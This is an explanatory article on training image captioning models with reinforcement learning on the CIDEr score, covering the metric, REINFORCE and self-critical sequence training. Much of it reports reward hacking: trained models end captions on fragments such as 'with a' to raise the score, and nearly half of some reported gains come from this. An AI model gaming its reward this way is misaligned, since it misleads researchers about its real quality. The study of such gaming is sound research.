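# Training image captioning models on the CIDEr score: higher scores, narrower vocabulary

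## How image captions are written and scored by machine

An image captioning model is a neural network that takes an image and writes a one-sentence description of it, word by word. Researchers want to score these captions without asking people each time, and one of the most widely used automatic scores is CIDEr, which measures how many word sequences a machine caption shares with captions people wrote for the same image. From 2016, researchers also used reinforcement learning to train models on the CIDEr score itself. Scores rose sharply, but the captions used fewer different words, and similar images tended to get the same safe description.

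### The COCO captions

Most of this work uses one dataset, COCO (Common Objects in Context), which contains everyday photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes how the captions were collected. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote just over a million captions, usually five per image, each at least eight words long. They were instructed to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details and give nobody a proper name. They were not asked to write captions that would distinguish an image from similar ones.

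The organisers kept the captions of the official test images private, so researchers mostly use a split of the public images from *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Fei-Fei, 2014). It has 113,287 images for training, 5,000 for validation (choosing settings) and 5,000 for testing. *Adjudicated Captioning* (2026) still reports CIDEr on the same 5,000 test images. The human captions against which a machine caption is scored are called its reference captions. *ZOMP* (2026) reports 25,010 of them for the test images, because ten images have six captions and the other 4,990 have five.

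### Writing a caption word by word

The system in *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) shows the basic design most clearly. A vision network turns the image into a list of numbers. From that list, a language network computes a probability for every word in its dictionary as the first word of the caption. One word is chosen and fed back in as input, and the network computes probabilities for the second word. This repeats until the end-of-sequence token, which marks the caption as finished, is chosen. Later models replaced the parts with stronger ones but kept this loop. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times in the data and still had a dictionary of 10,096 words.

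The standard first stage of training is cross-entropy training. For a human caption with words $w_1^*, \dots, w_T^*$ and an image $I$, it minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t^* \mid w_1^*, \dots, w_{t-1}^*, I).$$

At each position in a human-written caption, the network receives the image and the preceding words, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the word the person wrote next. A probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, while one in a hundred adds 4.6. Because five people describe the same image differently, the network gets a low loss by spreading probability over the words people might use, roughly in proportion to how often they use them.

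In training, the words before position $t$ always come from a person, but when the network captions a new image, it has to continue from its own earlier words. One odd word can put it in a situation that never arose in training, which leads to further errors. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) tested a partial fix, which was to replace some of the human words in the training input with the model's own, more and more often as training went on. CIDEr rose from 89.5 to 92.1 (on the common scale that multiplies the score by 100). Substituting words picked uniformly at random gave 90.9, though, so perhaps half of the gain had little to do with the model's own mistakes.

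Ranzato and colleagues' second objection was that cross-entropy scores one word at a time, while researchers judge the finished sentence with a metric that has no gradient to train on. Reinforcement fine-tuning was an answer to both problems. The model samples whole captions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

A trained model gives only probabilities, and there are several ways to get a caption out of them:

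- Greedy decoding takes the most probable next word at every step, and the result is the greedy caption.
- Sampling draws each next word at random according to the model's probabilities.
- Temperature is a number $T$ that divides the model's raw word scores before they become probabilities, so that a value below 1 favours the likely words and a value above 1 evens out the odds.
- Beam search carries the $k$ most probable partial captions forward at each step and outputs the most probable complete caption it finds.

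The decoding method affects variety considerably, even when the model stays the same. Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, sampled five captions per test image from a model trained only with cross-entropy. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.33 reduced the number of different words across all the captions from 4,875 to 1,219, and the captions matched the references better. Vinyals and colleagues found that with a beam of 20, 80% of their model's best captions were word-for-word copies of training captions. Reducing the beam to 3 lowered this to 60% and also raised CIDEr, which surprised them. A count of different words therefore means little without the decoding settings.

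### From word overlap to CIDEr

Early captioning research borrowed its scores from machine translation and text summarisation. These scores all compare a candidate caption with reference captions, and most do this using n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words.

- BLEU is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference, with a penalty for captions that are too short.
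- ROUGE looks mainly at how much of the references the candidate recovers; the version common in captioning uses the longest series of words that two sentences have in the same order.
- METEOR aligns the words of the two sentences, accepting synonyms and different forms of the same word, and lowers the score when the matches are scattered.

None of these scores uses a word's rarity across images to tell whether it is informative or empty. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) based *CIDEr* (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation) on that distinction. It is computed in four steps.

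First, cut the candidate $c$ and each of the $m$ references $s_1, \dots, s_m$ into n-grams, separately for $n$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4. (The original version first reduces words to their stems, so that "fishes" and "fishing" count as the same word.)

Second, give each n-gram $k$ in a sentence $s$ a weight:

$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \times \log\frac{N}{N_k}.$$

Here $h_k(s)$ is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the sentence, $N$ is the number of images in the dataset, and $N_k$ is the number of images with that n-gram in any of their references. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency, which is zero for an n-gram found in the references of every image and larger for rarer n-grams.

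Third, treat the weights of a sentence as a vector $\mathbf{g}^n$ and take the cosine similarity between the candidate's vector and that of each reference. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if the sentences share no weighted n-gram. Average over the references:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\mathbf{g}^n(c)\cdot \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

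Fourth, CIDEr is the plain mean of these values for $n$ = 1 to 4.

Vedantam and colleagues expected that a system optimised for CIDEr might produce sentences that score high but read badly to people, which they called gaming. They made three changes to prevent this, producing CIDEr-D, the variant that the COCO evaluation server uses and that later became the usual training reward. CIDEr-D drops stemming, which hides wrong word forms. Because a long sentence that repeats words the system is confident about can score too well, CIDEr-D also multiplies each cosine by a length penalty of $e^{-d^2/72}$, where $d$ is the difference in length between candidate and reference. The penalty factor is 0.99 for a difference of one word and 0.61 for six. A system could still repeat words until it reached the right length, so CIDEr-D gives no credit for an n-gram beyond the number of times the reference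 contains it. A final factor of 10 brings typical values into the range of other scores. The two versions rank sentences similarly (a rank correlation of 0.94), but training models on CIDEr-D later exposed remaining weaknesses.

### A worked example

A hypothetical photograph has three reference captions: "a dog stands on a beach", "a dog runs on a beach" and "a wet dog on a beach". Two models describe it accurately, one as "a dog on a beach" and the other as "a wet shaggy dog on a beach".

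Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images. The word "a" occurs in the references for all of them, so its weight is 0. "On" occurs in the references for 500 images and has a weight of log 2 = 0.69. The weights are 2.30 for "stands" (100 images), 3.00 for "dog" and "runs" (50 each), 3.91 for "beach" (20), 4.61 for "wet" (10) and 5.30 for "shaggy" (5). Sentence length cancels out of the cosine, so these weights are enough to score single words.

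The plain caption shares "dog", "on" and "beach" with every reference. Its cosines with the three references are 0.91, 0.86 and 0.73, which average 0.83. The detailed caption shares the same three words with the first two references, but "wet" and "shaggy" make its vector much longer without matching anything, so the cosines drop to 0.52 and 0.50. The third reference does contain "wet", and the cosine there is 0.79, which brings the average to 0.60.

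The calculation for longer sequences is simpler if all n-grams of the same length have equal weight. The cosine is then the number of shared n-grams divided by the square root of the product of the two sentences' n-gram counts.

| Length of n-gram | "a dog on a beach" | "a wet shaggy dog on a beach" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| CIDEr (mean) | 0.51 | 0.37 |

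Under CIDEr-D these become about 5.0 and 3.7. Clipping changes nothing, and both captions differ from every reference by one word in length.

Without "shaggy", the second caption would be identical to the third reference and would score 0.55, more than the plain one. Adding that one accurate adjective lowers the score by a third. Detail can raise the score if a reference writer chose the same detail and the same word for it. If none did, a rare word lowers the score more than a common one would, because the weight that makes a matched rare word valuable also lengthens the caption's vector when the word is unmatched.

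Chen and colleagues used the COCO captions to estimate how often people choose the same word. When an elephant is in the picture, people nearly always write "elephant". They use adjectives such as "bright" inconsistently, partly because they often leave attributes out and partly because they have several words for the same attribute. Nouns for the main objects are therefore much safer than adjectives for a writer who wants a high score.

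### What the original tests measured

Vedantam and colleagues set out to measure how human-like a caption is, rather than how good it is. "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like", they wrote. To get a human standard, they showed workers a reference caption and two candidate captions, without the image, and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference. Three workers judged each triplet. The researchers repeated this with up to 48 references per image to find which candidate was closer to the way most people had described it. They counted an automatic score as correct on a pair if it was higher for that same candidate.

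The references came from two new datasets with 50 captions per image, one of 1,000 photographs and one of 500 clip-art scenes. With 48 references, CIDEr matched the human verdict on 84% of the pairs in both datasets, the highest rate of the four scores. On the photographs, people who did the same task with 24 references matched the verdict 90% of the time, while CIDEr reached 82%.

CIDEr's accuracy varied with the kind of captions being compared. Given two correct human captions of the same photograph, it picked the right one 71.8% of the time, and given two machine captions, 72.2%, both several points ahead of the next best score. Given a human caption and a machine caption, it was right 92.1% of the time, the lowest of the four scores, compared with 96.4% for METEOR. METEOR also did better than CIDEr on the photographs when there were only five reference captions, the number that nearly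 every image in the usual COCO split has. The case for CIDEr as a measure of consensus is therefore strongest with more references than most later work used.

In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) compared many scores with a set of expert ratings of caption quality. CIDEr's rank correlation with the expert ratings was 0.44, compared with 0.31 for BLEU and 0.58 for the best newer scores, which take the image into account. Because CIDEr doesn't use the image, it treats a true detail missing from the reference captions the same way as an error.

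In an example from the CIDEr paper's appendix, Vedantam and colleagues took 48 people's captions for a photograph of someone fishing from a canoe and scored each against the other 47. "A man is fishing in a canoe on a lake" ranked first. "A lone fisherman sits in a canoe with a pole in the water" ranked 46th, one place above a garbled sentence about a man rowing a man.

Even before anyone had trained a captioning model on CIDEr, machine captions could agree more closely with the reference captions than human captions did and still be judged worse. Vinyals and colleagues report that in the 2015 COCO captioning challenge, the top entry had a CIDEr score of 0.943 with five references per image, while captions written by people scored 0.854. Human judges rated 27% of the captions from Vinyals and colleagues' system, one of the two joint winners, as equal to or better than a human caption, compared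 with 64% of the captions written by people. They also found the machine captions less detailed. The organisers had chosen CIDEr to rank the teams, so Vinyals and colleagues had used it to choose their model's settings, including the beam size.

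## Training directly on the score, 2015 to 2017

Cross-entropy training had two problems, exposure bias and a mismatch between the training loss and the scores researchers use to judge captions. Training on the score itself would remove both, but none of these scores is differentiable.

### Why ordinary gradients fail

A neural network learns by gradient descent. The training program computes how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for cross-entropy because the loss depends on probabilities, which change smoothly with the weights.

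CIDEr depends only on the finished sentence. Suppose a small change in the model's weights raises the probability of "beach" from 0.40 to 0.41 while "shore" stays at 0.30. Greedy decoding still picks "beach", so the caption and its score stay the same and the gradient is zero. If a change tips the choice to another word, the score jumps, and the gradient is undefined at that point.

The way round this is to optimise the average score of the captions the model might sample. For a given image, let $p_\theta(c)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ samples the caption $c$, and let $r(c)$ be the score of that caption, its reward. The expected reward is

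$$J(\theta) = \sum_c p_\theta(c)\, r(c).$$

Each $r(c)$ is a fixed number and the weights affect only the probabilities, so $J$ is smooth. But the sum is too long to compute. With a dictionary of 10,000 words and captions of 15 words, it has about $10^{60}$ terms.

### REINFORCE and the baseline

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to estimate the gradient of such a sum from samples. He named the method REINFORCE. It rests on one identity: because $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, one can write $\nabla p$ as $p\,\nabla \log p$. Then

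$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_c r(c)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(c) = \sum_c p_\theta(c)\, r(c)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\theta}\big[r(c)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c)\big].$$

The last expression is an average over captions drawn from the model, so a single sampled caption gives an estimate of it. The program samples a caption, scores it, and multiplies the score by the gradient of the caption's log-probability. The log-probability is a sum over the words, which the program can differentiate in the usual way, and it never needs the derivative of the score. Williams also covered the case where a network makes a series of choices and gets one reward at the end, as in captioning.

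Estimates from one sample are very noisy. CIDEr is never negative, so plain REINFORCE pushes up practically every caption it samples, bad ones included, and only the size of the push differs. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward helps, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c)\big] = b \sum_c \nabla_\theta p_\theta(c) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_c p_\theta(c) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

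The baseline may depend on the image or on the weights, as long as it does not depend on the sampled caption.

A model with only two possible captions shows the benefit of a baseline. Each caption has probability 0.5, and they score 1.2 and 1.0. Training estimates the gradient with respect to the better caption's logit, the raw number that the softmax function turns into a probability. Without a baseline, sampling the better caption gives an estimate of 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and sampling the worse one gives 1.0 × (−0.5) = −0.5. Their average, 0.05, is the correct gradient, but each estimate is at least ten times too large in magnitude, and the second has the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline of 1.1 from each score makes both estimates exactly 0.05.

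Williams had no theory of which baseline to choose. Much of the later work on captions was about that choice.

### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues were the first to apply REINFORCE to captioning, in a method called MIXER. They could not get REINFORCE to work from a random start, because an untrained network is very unlikely to produce a caption that receives much reward. MIXER therefore begins with 20 epochs (passes through the data) of cross-entropy training. REINFORCE then trains the last two words of each caption, with BLEU as the reward, while cross-entropy continues to train the earlier words. Every five epochs, REINFORCE takes over two more words, until it covers the whole caption. A small linear model learns to predict the reward from the network's internal state, and its prediction serves as the baseline.

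BLEU-4, which counts sequences of up to four words, rose from 27.8 to 29.16 on COCO. In a parallel experiment on writing news headlines, Ranzato and colleagues found that improving one score could lower another. Training on BLEU raised BLEU from 8.16 to 9.32, but training on ROUGE lowered BLEU to 5.80.

MIXER was also hard to tune. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) reimplemented it in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* and needed ten runs with different settings to get its best result. Their own method estimates how good each word is by completing the caption several times from that point and averaging the scores. It was more stable than MIXER and took only about twice as long as cross-entropy training.

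### Self-critical sequence training

Rennie and colleagues got rid of both the schedule and the learned baseline. In self-critical sequence training (SCST), the model first goes through cross-entropy training. Then, for each training image, the program does the following:

1. It samples a caption $w^s$ from the model's probabilities.
2. It computes the reward $r(w^s)$, the CIDEr-D score against the reference captions.
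3. It generates the greedy caption $\hat{w}$ for the same image and computes $r(\hat{w})$.
4. It raises the probability of the sampled caption if that caption beat the greedy one and lowers it if it lost, in proportion to the difference.

The greedy caption's score is the baseline, and it costs one extra pass through the network. At position $t$, the gradient of the loss for the logits $s_t$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t} = \big(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\big)\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t) - \mathbf{1}_{w^s_t}\big).$$

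Here $p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$ is the list of next-word probabilities given the network's state $h_t$, and $\mathbf{1}_{w^s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the sampled word and 0 for all others. The cross-entropy gradient is the second factor alone, with the word from the human caption in place of the sampled one. SCST trains on the model's own caption as if a person had written it, but with the first factor as a weight, which can be negative.

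The photograph of the dog on the beach from the previous section can serve for one update. The greedy caption is "a dog on a beach", with a reward of 5.0. The model samples "a wet shaggy dog on a beach", which earns 3.7, so the difference is −1.3. (Real references agree much less than these three, and typical rewards are nearer 1.) Suppose that after the first "a" the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.70, "wet" 0.20 and "brown" 0.10. With a step size of 0.1, applied directly to the logits for simplicity, the update is:

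| Next word | Probability before | Gradient of the loss | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.700 | −1.3 × 0.70 = −0.91 | +0.091 | 0.731 |
| wet | 0.200 | −1.3 × (0.20 − 1) = +1.04 | −0.104 | 0.172 |
| brown | 0.100 | −1.3 × 0.10 = −0.13 | +0.013 | 0.097 |

"Dog", already the most probable word, gains all the probability that "wet" loses and a little from "brown". This effect is relevant to the later loss of rare words.

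The update also lowered the probability of "wet", even though one of the three references contains that word and "shaggy" caused the low score. If the model had sampled "a wet dog on a beach", the reward would have been 5.5, the difference would have been +0.5, and the update would have raised the probability of "wet". Every word in a sampled caption gets the same difference, regardless of how much it contributed to the score. This evens out over many samples, but it adds noise.

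In *Actor-Critic Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Zhang, Sung and colleagues (2017) called equal credit for every word "a clearly invalid assumption" and trained a second network to predict the reward from a partial caption. They reached a CIDEr score of 116.2, compared with 114.0 for SCST on the same image features. In *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured the value of a word by completing the caption before and after it, and reached up to 115.4, compared with 112.7 for SCST. Rennie and colleagues had tried a word-by-word baseline and found no significant gain. Assigning credit to single words seems to add two or three points at most, and all of these methods still maximize the same expected CIDEr.

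The SCST loss contains only the reward. The model starts from cross-entropy training, but no term in the loss penalises it for moving away from that starting point, and the human captions count only through their n-gram overlap with the samples. The loss therefore does not discourage changes in wording that leave CIDEr the same or raise it. The only limits on drift were a learning rate one tenth of the initial rate in cross-entropy training and the decision when to stop. Fine-tuning of language models now often includes a penalty for drift. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one that is subtracted from the reward and grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

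### How far the scores rose

Rennie and colleagues compared the methods on their simplest model, which reduces each image to a single list of 2,048 numbers. With greedy decoding on the usual 5,000 test images, the model's CIDEr score was 90.9 after cross-entropy training, 101.9 after MIXER without a baseline, 104.9 after MIXER with its learned baseline, and 106.3 after SCST. Training on CIDEr without a baseline therefore accounted for 11.0 of the 15.4 points gained, and SCST's greedy baseline gave a score 1.4 points higher than MIXER's learned one.

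The pattern was similar for a stronger model with attention, a mechanism that weights different regions of the image for each word. Plain REINFORCE averaged 110.4 over four runs, the learned baseline 113.2 and SCST 113.8. Dropping MIXER's gradual schedule on COCO made training faster and the scores equal or better. SCST's main attraction was probably its simplicity, since it has no second network to train and no schedule to tune.

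An ensemble of four attention models, which combines their predictions, scored 114.7 CIDEr on the official COCO server. The previous best, as of April 2017, was 104.9. CIDEr measures how similar a caption is to human-written captions of the same image, and the ensemble scored almost 30 points higher than the human captions in the 2015 challenge.

It is harder to tell how much of the ten-point lead on the server came from SCST. Rennie and colleagues had cut short the cross-entropy training of those four models to leave more room for exploration, so their scores before SCST were somewhat low. A second ensemble, with full cross-entropy training, rose from 106.5 to 115.2 on the public test images with beam search, and that gain of 8.7 points is the fairer estimate of what SCST adds to strong models.

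Later researchers mostly changed the baseline. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) samples five captions per image and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the other four. This raised CIDEr from 126.6 to 129.6 on a Transformer, a newer type of network that was by then used in captioning. Both baselines have also been used to train language models on human preferences. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a method that subtracts the reward of the greedy response, and *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that averaging over the other samples beat PPO, a more elaborate algorithm.

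### Why CIDEr became the standard reward

SCST works with any score, so Rennie and colleagues trained their simplest model on each of four scores in turn and tested every version on all four:

| Tested on | Cross-entropy only | Trained on CIDEr | Trained on BLEU | Trained on ROUGE-L | Trained on METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 90.9 | 106.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 80.5 |
| BLEU-4 | 28.6 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
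| ROUGE-L | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| METEOR | 24.1 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 25.9 |

Each score is highest for the model trained on it. Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered CIDEr by 10.4 points, and BLEU and ROUGE also fell. Training on CIDEr raised all four scores, and the resulting model's METEOR score was within 0.4 points of that of the model trained on METEOR. Training on BLEU or ROUGE also raised all four, but the gains on the other scores were mostly smaller than with CIDEr. Rennie and colleagues also tried training on combinations of scores, but could not beat the overall performance of CIDEr alone. They then focused on CIDEr, with the end-of-sequence token counted as a word in the reward.

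This was a good argument for anyone who wanted a high place on the leaderboard, but it is weaker as evidence of better captions. All four scores measure overlap with the same reference captions, so a model that moves towards the most common wording can raise all of them at once. The result also did not fully hold in other set-ups. When Liu and colleagues trained on CIDEr with their own method, CIDEr on the official server rose from 94.7 to 99.5, but METEOR fell from 25.1 to 24.9.

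Liu and colleagues set two conditions for a reward. Captions that people consider good should get high scores, and captions with high scores should be ones that people consider good. Their example of a score that meets the first condition but fails the second was SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations described in captions. SPICE ranked human captions above machine captions, but training on it produced sentences such as one about a bus that continued "on a city street on a street with a bus on the street". Grammar had little effect on the score, so the training did nothing to keep sentences grammatical.

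They then asked people to rate captions for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent. Raters judged 38% of the captions from the cross-entropy model to be at least okay; in a separate check, 87% of human-written captions were rated that highly. A model trained on a weighted mix of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE did significantly better than the cross-entropy model. Raters put a model trained on SPICE and CIDEr together (SPIDEr) four percentage points above the mixed-score model, although it was lower on all the standard scores. The raters did not see captions from a model trained on CIDEr alone.

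The field nevertheless adopted CIDEr alone. In 2020 Luo described SCST as the new standard for training captioning models, and *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) still calls cross-entropy training followed by SCST on CIDEr-D standard practice.

### Early signs of a narrower model

Rennie and colleagues plotted the entropy of the next-word distribution during training, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, for SCST and for the learned baseline. They did not count how many different words their models used, and their discussion of these experiments is about the variance of the gradient. They noted that in the first epoch, most sampled captions scored well below the greedy caption, so the early updates mostly lowered the probability of sampled captions.

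Each example caption comes with the average log-probability of its words. For a COCO test photograph of a bird, the attention ensemble's first choice was "a white bird flying over a body of water" both before and after SCST. The average rose from −0.455 to −0.025, which corresponds to an increase in the typical word probability from 63% to 98%. Over nine words, the chance of sampling exactly this caption rose from under 2% to about 80%. At that point most samples are identical to the greedy caption, so the difference in score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

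For the same photograph, all three cross-entropy ensembles shown had a caption describing a fish in the bird's mouth among their five best, while none of the SCST ensembles did. This is only one photograph, and the fish may have been an error.

Rennie and colleagues presented the higher confidence as a strength, and in some cases the caption also improved. For a photograph of a boat in an unusual place, the attention ensemble's first choice changed from "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it" to "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". But confidence also rose where the caption was wrong. For a picture of a red car in the water, the simplest models produced "a person on a boat in the water" before SCST, with a typical word probability of 43%, and "a man riding a boat in the water" afterwards, with 88%.

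Results from beam search also suggest that training on the reward left so little probability on alternative captions that searching among them rarely found a better one. Beam search improves on greedy decoding when a caption that starts with a less probable word is more probable as a whole. After cross-entropy training, it added between 1.5 and 3.1 points of CIDEr to the four single models that Rennie and colleagues tested. After SCST, it added between 0 and 0.3. SCST's greedy baseline trains the model specifically to do well under greedy decoding, but it does not seem to be the cause, because attention models trained by REINFORCE with a learned baseline, or with none, gained just 0.1 and 0.3 points from beam search.

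## Sentence fragments that raise the score, 2017 to 2023

Self-critical sequence training makes a caption more probable whenever it scores higher than the greedy caption, even if it is not a complete sentence. Rennie and colleagues report in their supplement that when they left the end-of-sequence token out of the reward, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gain in CIDEr. CIDEr-D's length penalty and cap on repeated n-grams, both designed to prevent gaming, did not stop this.

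*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical example. A model trained with SCST scored 160.1 for the caption "a tall building with a clock tower with a", while such models averaged a little over 100.

### Why an unfinished caption can score higher

Suppose three people described a photograph as "a dog on a beach with a ball", "a dog plays on a beach" and "a dog with a stick on a beach". A model could write "a dog on a beach" or "a dog on a beach with a". The longer caption shares more n-grams with the first reference, which contains "beach with a", and is closer in length to the first and third references.

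The table shows the average similarity of each caption to the three references, including the length penalty. All n-grams of the same length have equal weight here. The table omits single words because "with" and "a" are so common that their weights are close to zero.

| Length of n-gram | "a dog on a beach" | "a dog on a beach with a" | First caption, end token counted | Second caption, end token counted |
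|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Mean | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Without the end-of-sequence token, the unfinished caption scores 0.08 higher. Finishing the phrase with a wrong guess, such as "with a frisbee", would lower its score from 0.47 to 0.43. People agree on "with a" more often than on the noun that follows, so stopping just before the noun can give a higher score.

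If the token counts as a word, the finished caption scores higher instead. Two of the references end in "on a beach" followed by the token, and the finished caption gets credit for matching that ending. The unfinished caption ends in "a" followed by the token, which matches nothing. Weighting all n-grams equally probably understates the effect, because people almost never end a caption on "a", and an unmatched n-gram lowers the score more when it is rare.

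The clock tower caption contains "with a" twice. The cap on repeated n-grams can remove the credit for the second occurrence, but it applies to each n-gram separately. "Tower with a" and "clock tower with a" are new n-grams, so they earn full credit if a reference contains them.

An extra n-gram doesn't need to match often to be worth adding. Suppose the caption's vector and the reference vectors are about equally long, with an average cosine of $s$. If the squared weight of the new n-gram is a fraction $x$ of the caption's squared vector length, and a share $p$ of the references contain it, the average cosine becomes

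$$\frac{s + p\,x}{\sqrt{1 + x}}.$$

This is larger than $s$ whenever $p$ is greater than $s/2$. A reward of 1 on CIDEr-D's scale from 0 to 10 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.1. An extra n-gram therefore raises a typical score, on average, if it has more than roughly a 5% chance of appearing in a given reference. Stock phrases probably meet this condition for many photographs.

Rennie and colleagues report that counting the end-of-sequence token "completely resolved this issue". They add that the reward has to apply to the first such token in the sampled caption, since otherwise the model isn't rewarded for finishing and its sentences run on. *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (Phan, Henter and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in captions for short videos, such as "a woman is talking to a", and reports that the same remedy "substantially prevents"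 incomplete sentences.

### How much of the gain came from fragments

Guo and colleagues measured the problem on two models trained with SCST, one with attention and a plain one without it. They found bad endings, such as "with a", "on a" and "of a", in 46.4% of the plain model's captions and 43.7% of the attention model's. They then removed these endings and scored the captions again:

| CIDEr | Plain model | Attention model |
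|---|---|---|
| After cross-entropy training | 89.8 | 95.1 |
| After SCST, captions as written | 101.8 | 105.7 |
| After SCST, bad endings removed | 96.1 | 100.8 |

SCST raised the plain model's score by 12.0 points, from 89.8 to 101.8. Removing the endings lowered it to 96.1, a loss of 5.7 points, or 47.5% of the gain. SCST raised the attention model's score by 10.6 points, from 95.1 to 105.7, and removing the endings lowered it to 100.8, a loss of 4.9 points, or 46% of the gain. Nearly half of each model's improvement therefore came from unwanted endings.

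The effect on METEOR, which the models were not trained on, was worse. Without the bad endings, the plain model scored 23.9 after SCST, down from 24.2 before it, and the attention model scored 24.1, down from 24.8. BLEU and ROUGE scores were still higher than after cross-entropy training.

On the official COCO server, 72.7% of the attention model's captions had bad endings. This rate depends only on the generated captions, so the larger number of reference captions there (40 per image) cannot explain the increase. Guo and colleagues offer no other explanation.

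The evidence does not show that half of every gain from SCST is spurious. Rennie and colleagues counted the end-of-sequence token, and their simplest model still gained about 15 points. Guo and colleagues' subtraction applies to models that had learned to rely on fragments, and with a corrected reward, the same training might have raised the score in other ways.

### Restricting which words the model can sample

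Guo and colleagues' remedy changed how captions were sampled but kept the same reward. They collected every four-word sequence that occurred at least five times in the COCO training captions. During reinforcement fine-tuning, the model could sample a word only if it formed one of these sequences with the three words before it. This cut the number of possible next words from more than 9,000 to 56 on average. They also sampled ten captions per image and trained on the one with the highest reward.

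The bad endings disappeared, and training converged almost twice as fast. The attention model scored 102.0 CIDEr, compared with 105.7 for ordinary SCST with its fragments and 100.8 without them. The plain model scored 96.7, compared with 101.8 and 96.1. On the server, the constraint lowered the score by 4.6 points, a serious loss for anyone competing on the leaderboard.

A second version replaced the list with a small language model trained on the COCO captions. It ruled out any next word whose probability fell below a threshold, which started at 0.00005 and doubled with every word. The attention model then scored 105.9 on the usual test images with no bad endings, slightly more than ordinary SCST scored with bad endings included. On the server, it still scored 5.0 points lower.

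Ten volunteers compared two captions for each of 200 test images, one from the four-word version of the attention model and one from ordinary SCST. Each image received at least five judgments. The volunteers preferred the four-word version's caption 400 times and the SCST caption 251 times, and rated the two about equal 349 times.

The preference is clear but modest, considering how often the other model stopped mid-phrase. In 60% of the judgments, the volunteers didn't prefer the constrained caption. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the advantage came from avoiding fragments, because the volunteers never saw ordinary SCST captions with the bad endings removed.

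### A setting that papers did not report

Five years later, Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi found in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token* (2023) that many researchers were still leaving the token out. They first measured the effect on the score by training a Transformer with cross-entropy from four random starting points, then fine-tuning each copy with and without the token in the reward.

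On the usual test images, models trained with the token scored 128.9 on average, and models trained without it scored 130.9. Without the token, about half of the captions ended in fragments, and nine in ten of these ended in "a". Removing the fragments lowered the average to about 127.4, 1.5 points below the models trained with the token, so the extra score came from the fragments.

Hu and colleagues also retrained three published models without the token. AoANet, a 2019 model, gained 4.1 points on the validation images and 3.4 on the test images. Its test score rose to 131.0, within a point of the score of X-Transformer, a 2020 model that they had trained with the token. The other two models gained between 1.6 and 2.7 points. This overlooked setting could therefore raise a score about as much as a year of improvements in model design.

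The setting is easy to get wrong because the program has to count the token both when it scores a caption and when it computes how many images each n-gram occurs in. Hu and colleagues tried all four combinations, and only counting the token in both steps prevented fragments. Leaving it out of both raised the score, but leaving it out of just one lowered it.

Readers of a paper could hardly notice the difference, since about half of the captions were still complete and a few well-chosen examples would look normal. Hu and colleagues therefore looked for the published code of 25 captioning papers from 2018 to 2022 and checked what they found. They classed 12 papers as counting the token and 8 as leaving it out, and found no code for the other 5. All 8 were from 2020 or later, and they made up half of the papers from those years with available code.

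Guo and colleagues don't say which setting they used. They probably omitted the token, because their rates of bad endings on the usual images are close to those Hu and colleagues got by omitting it.

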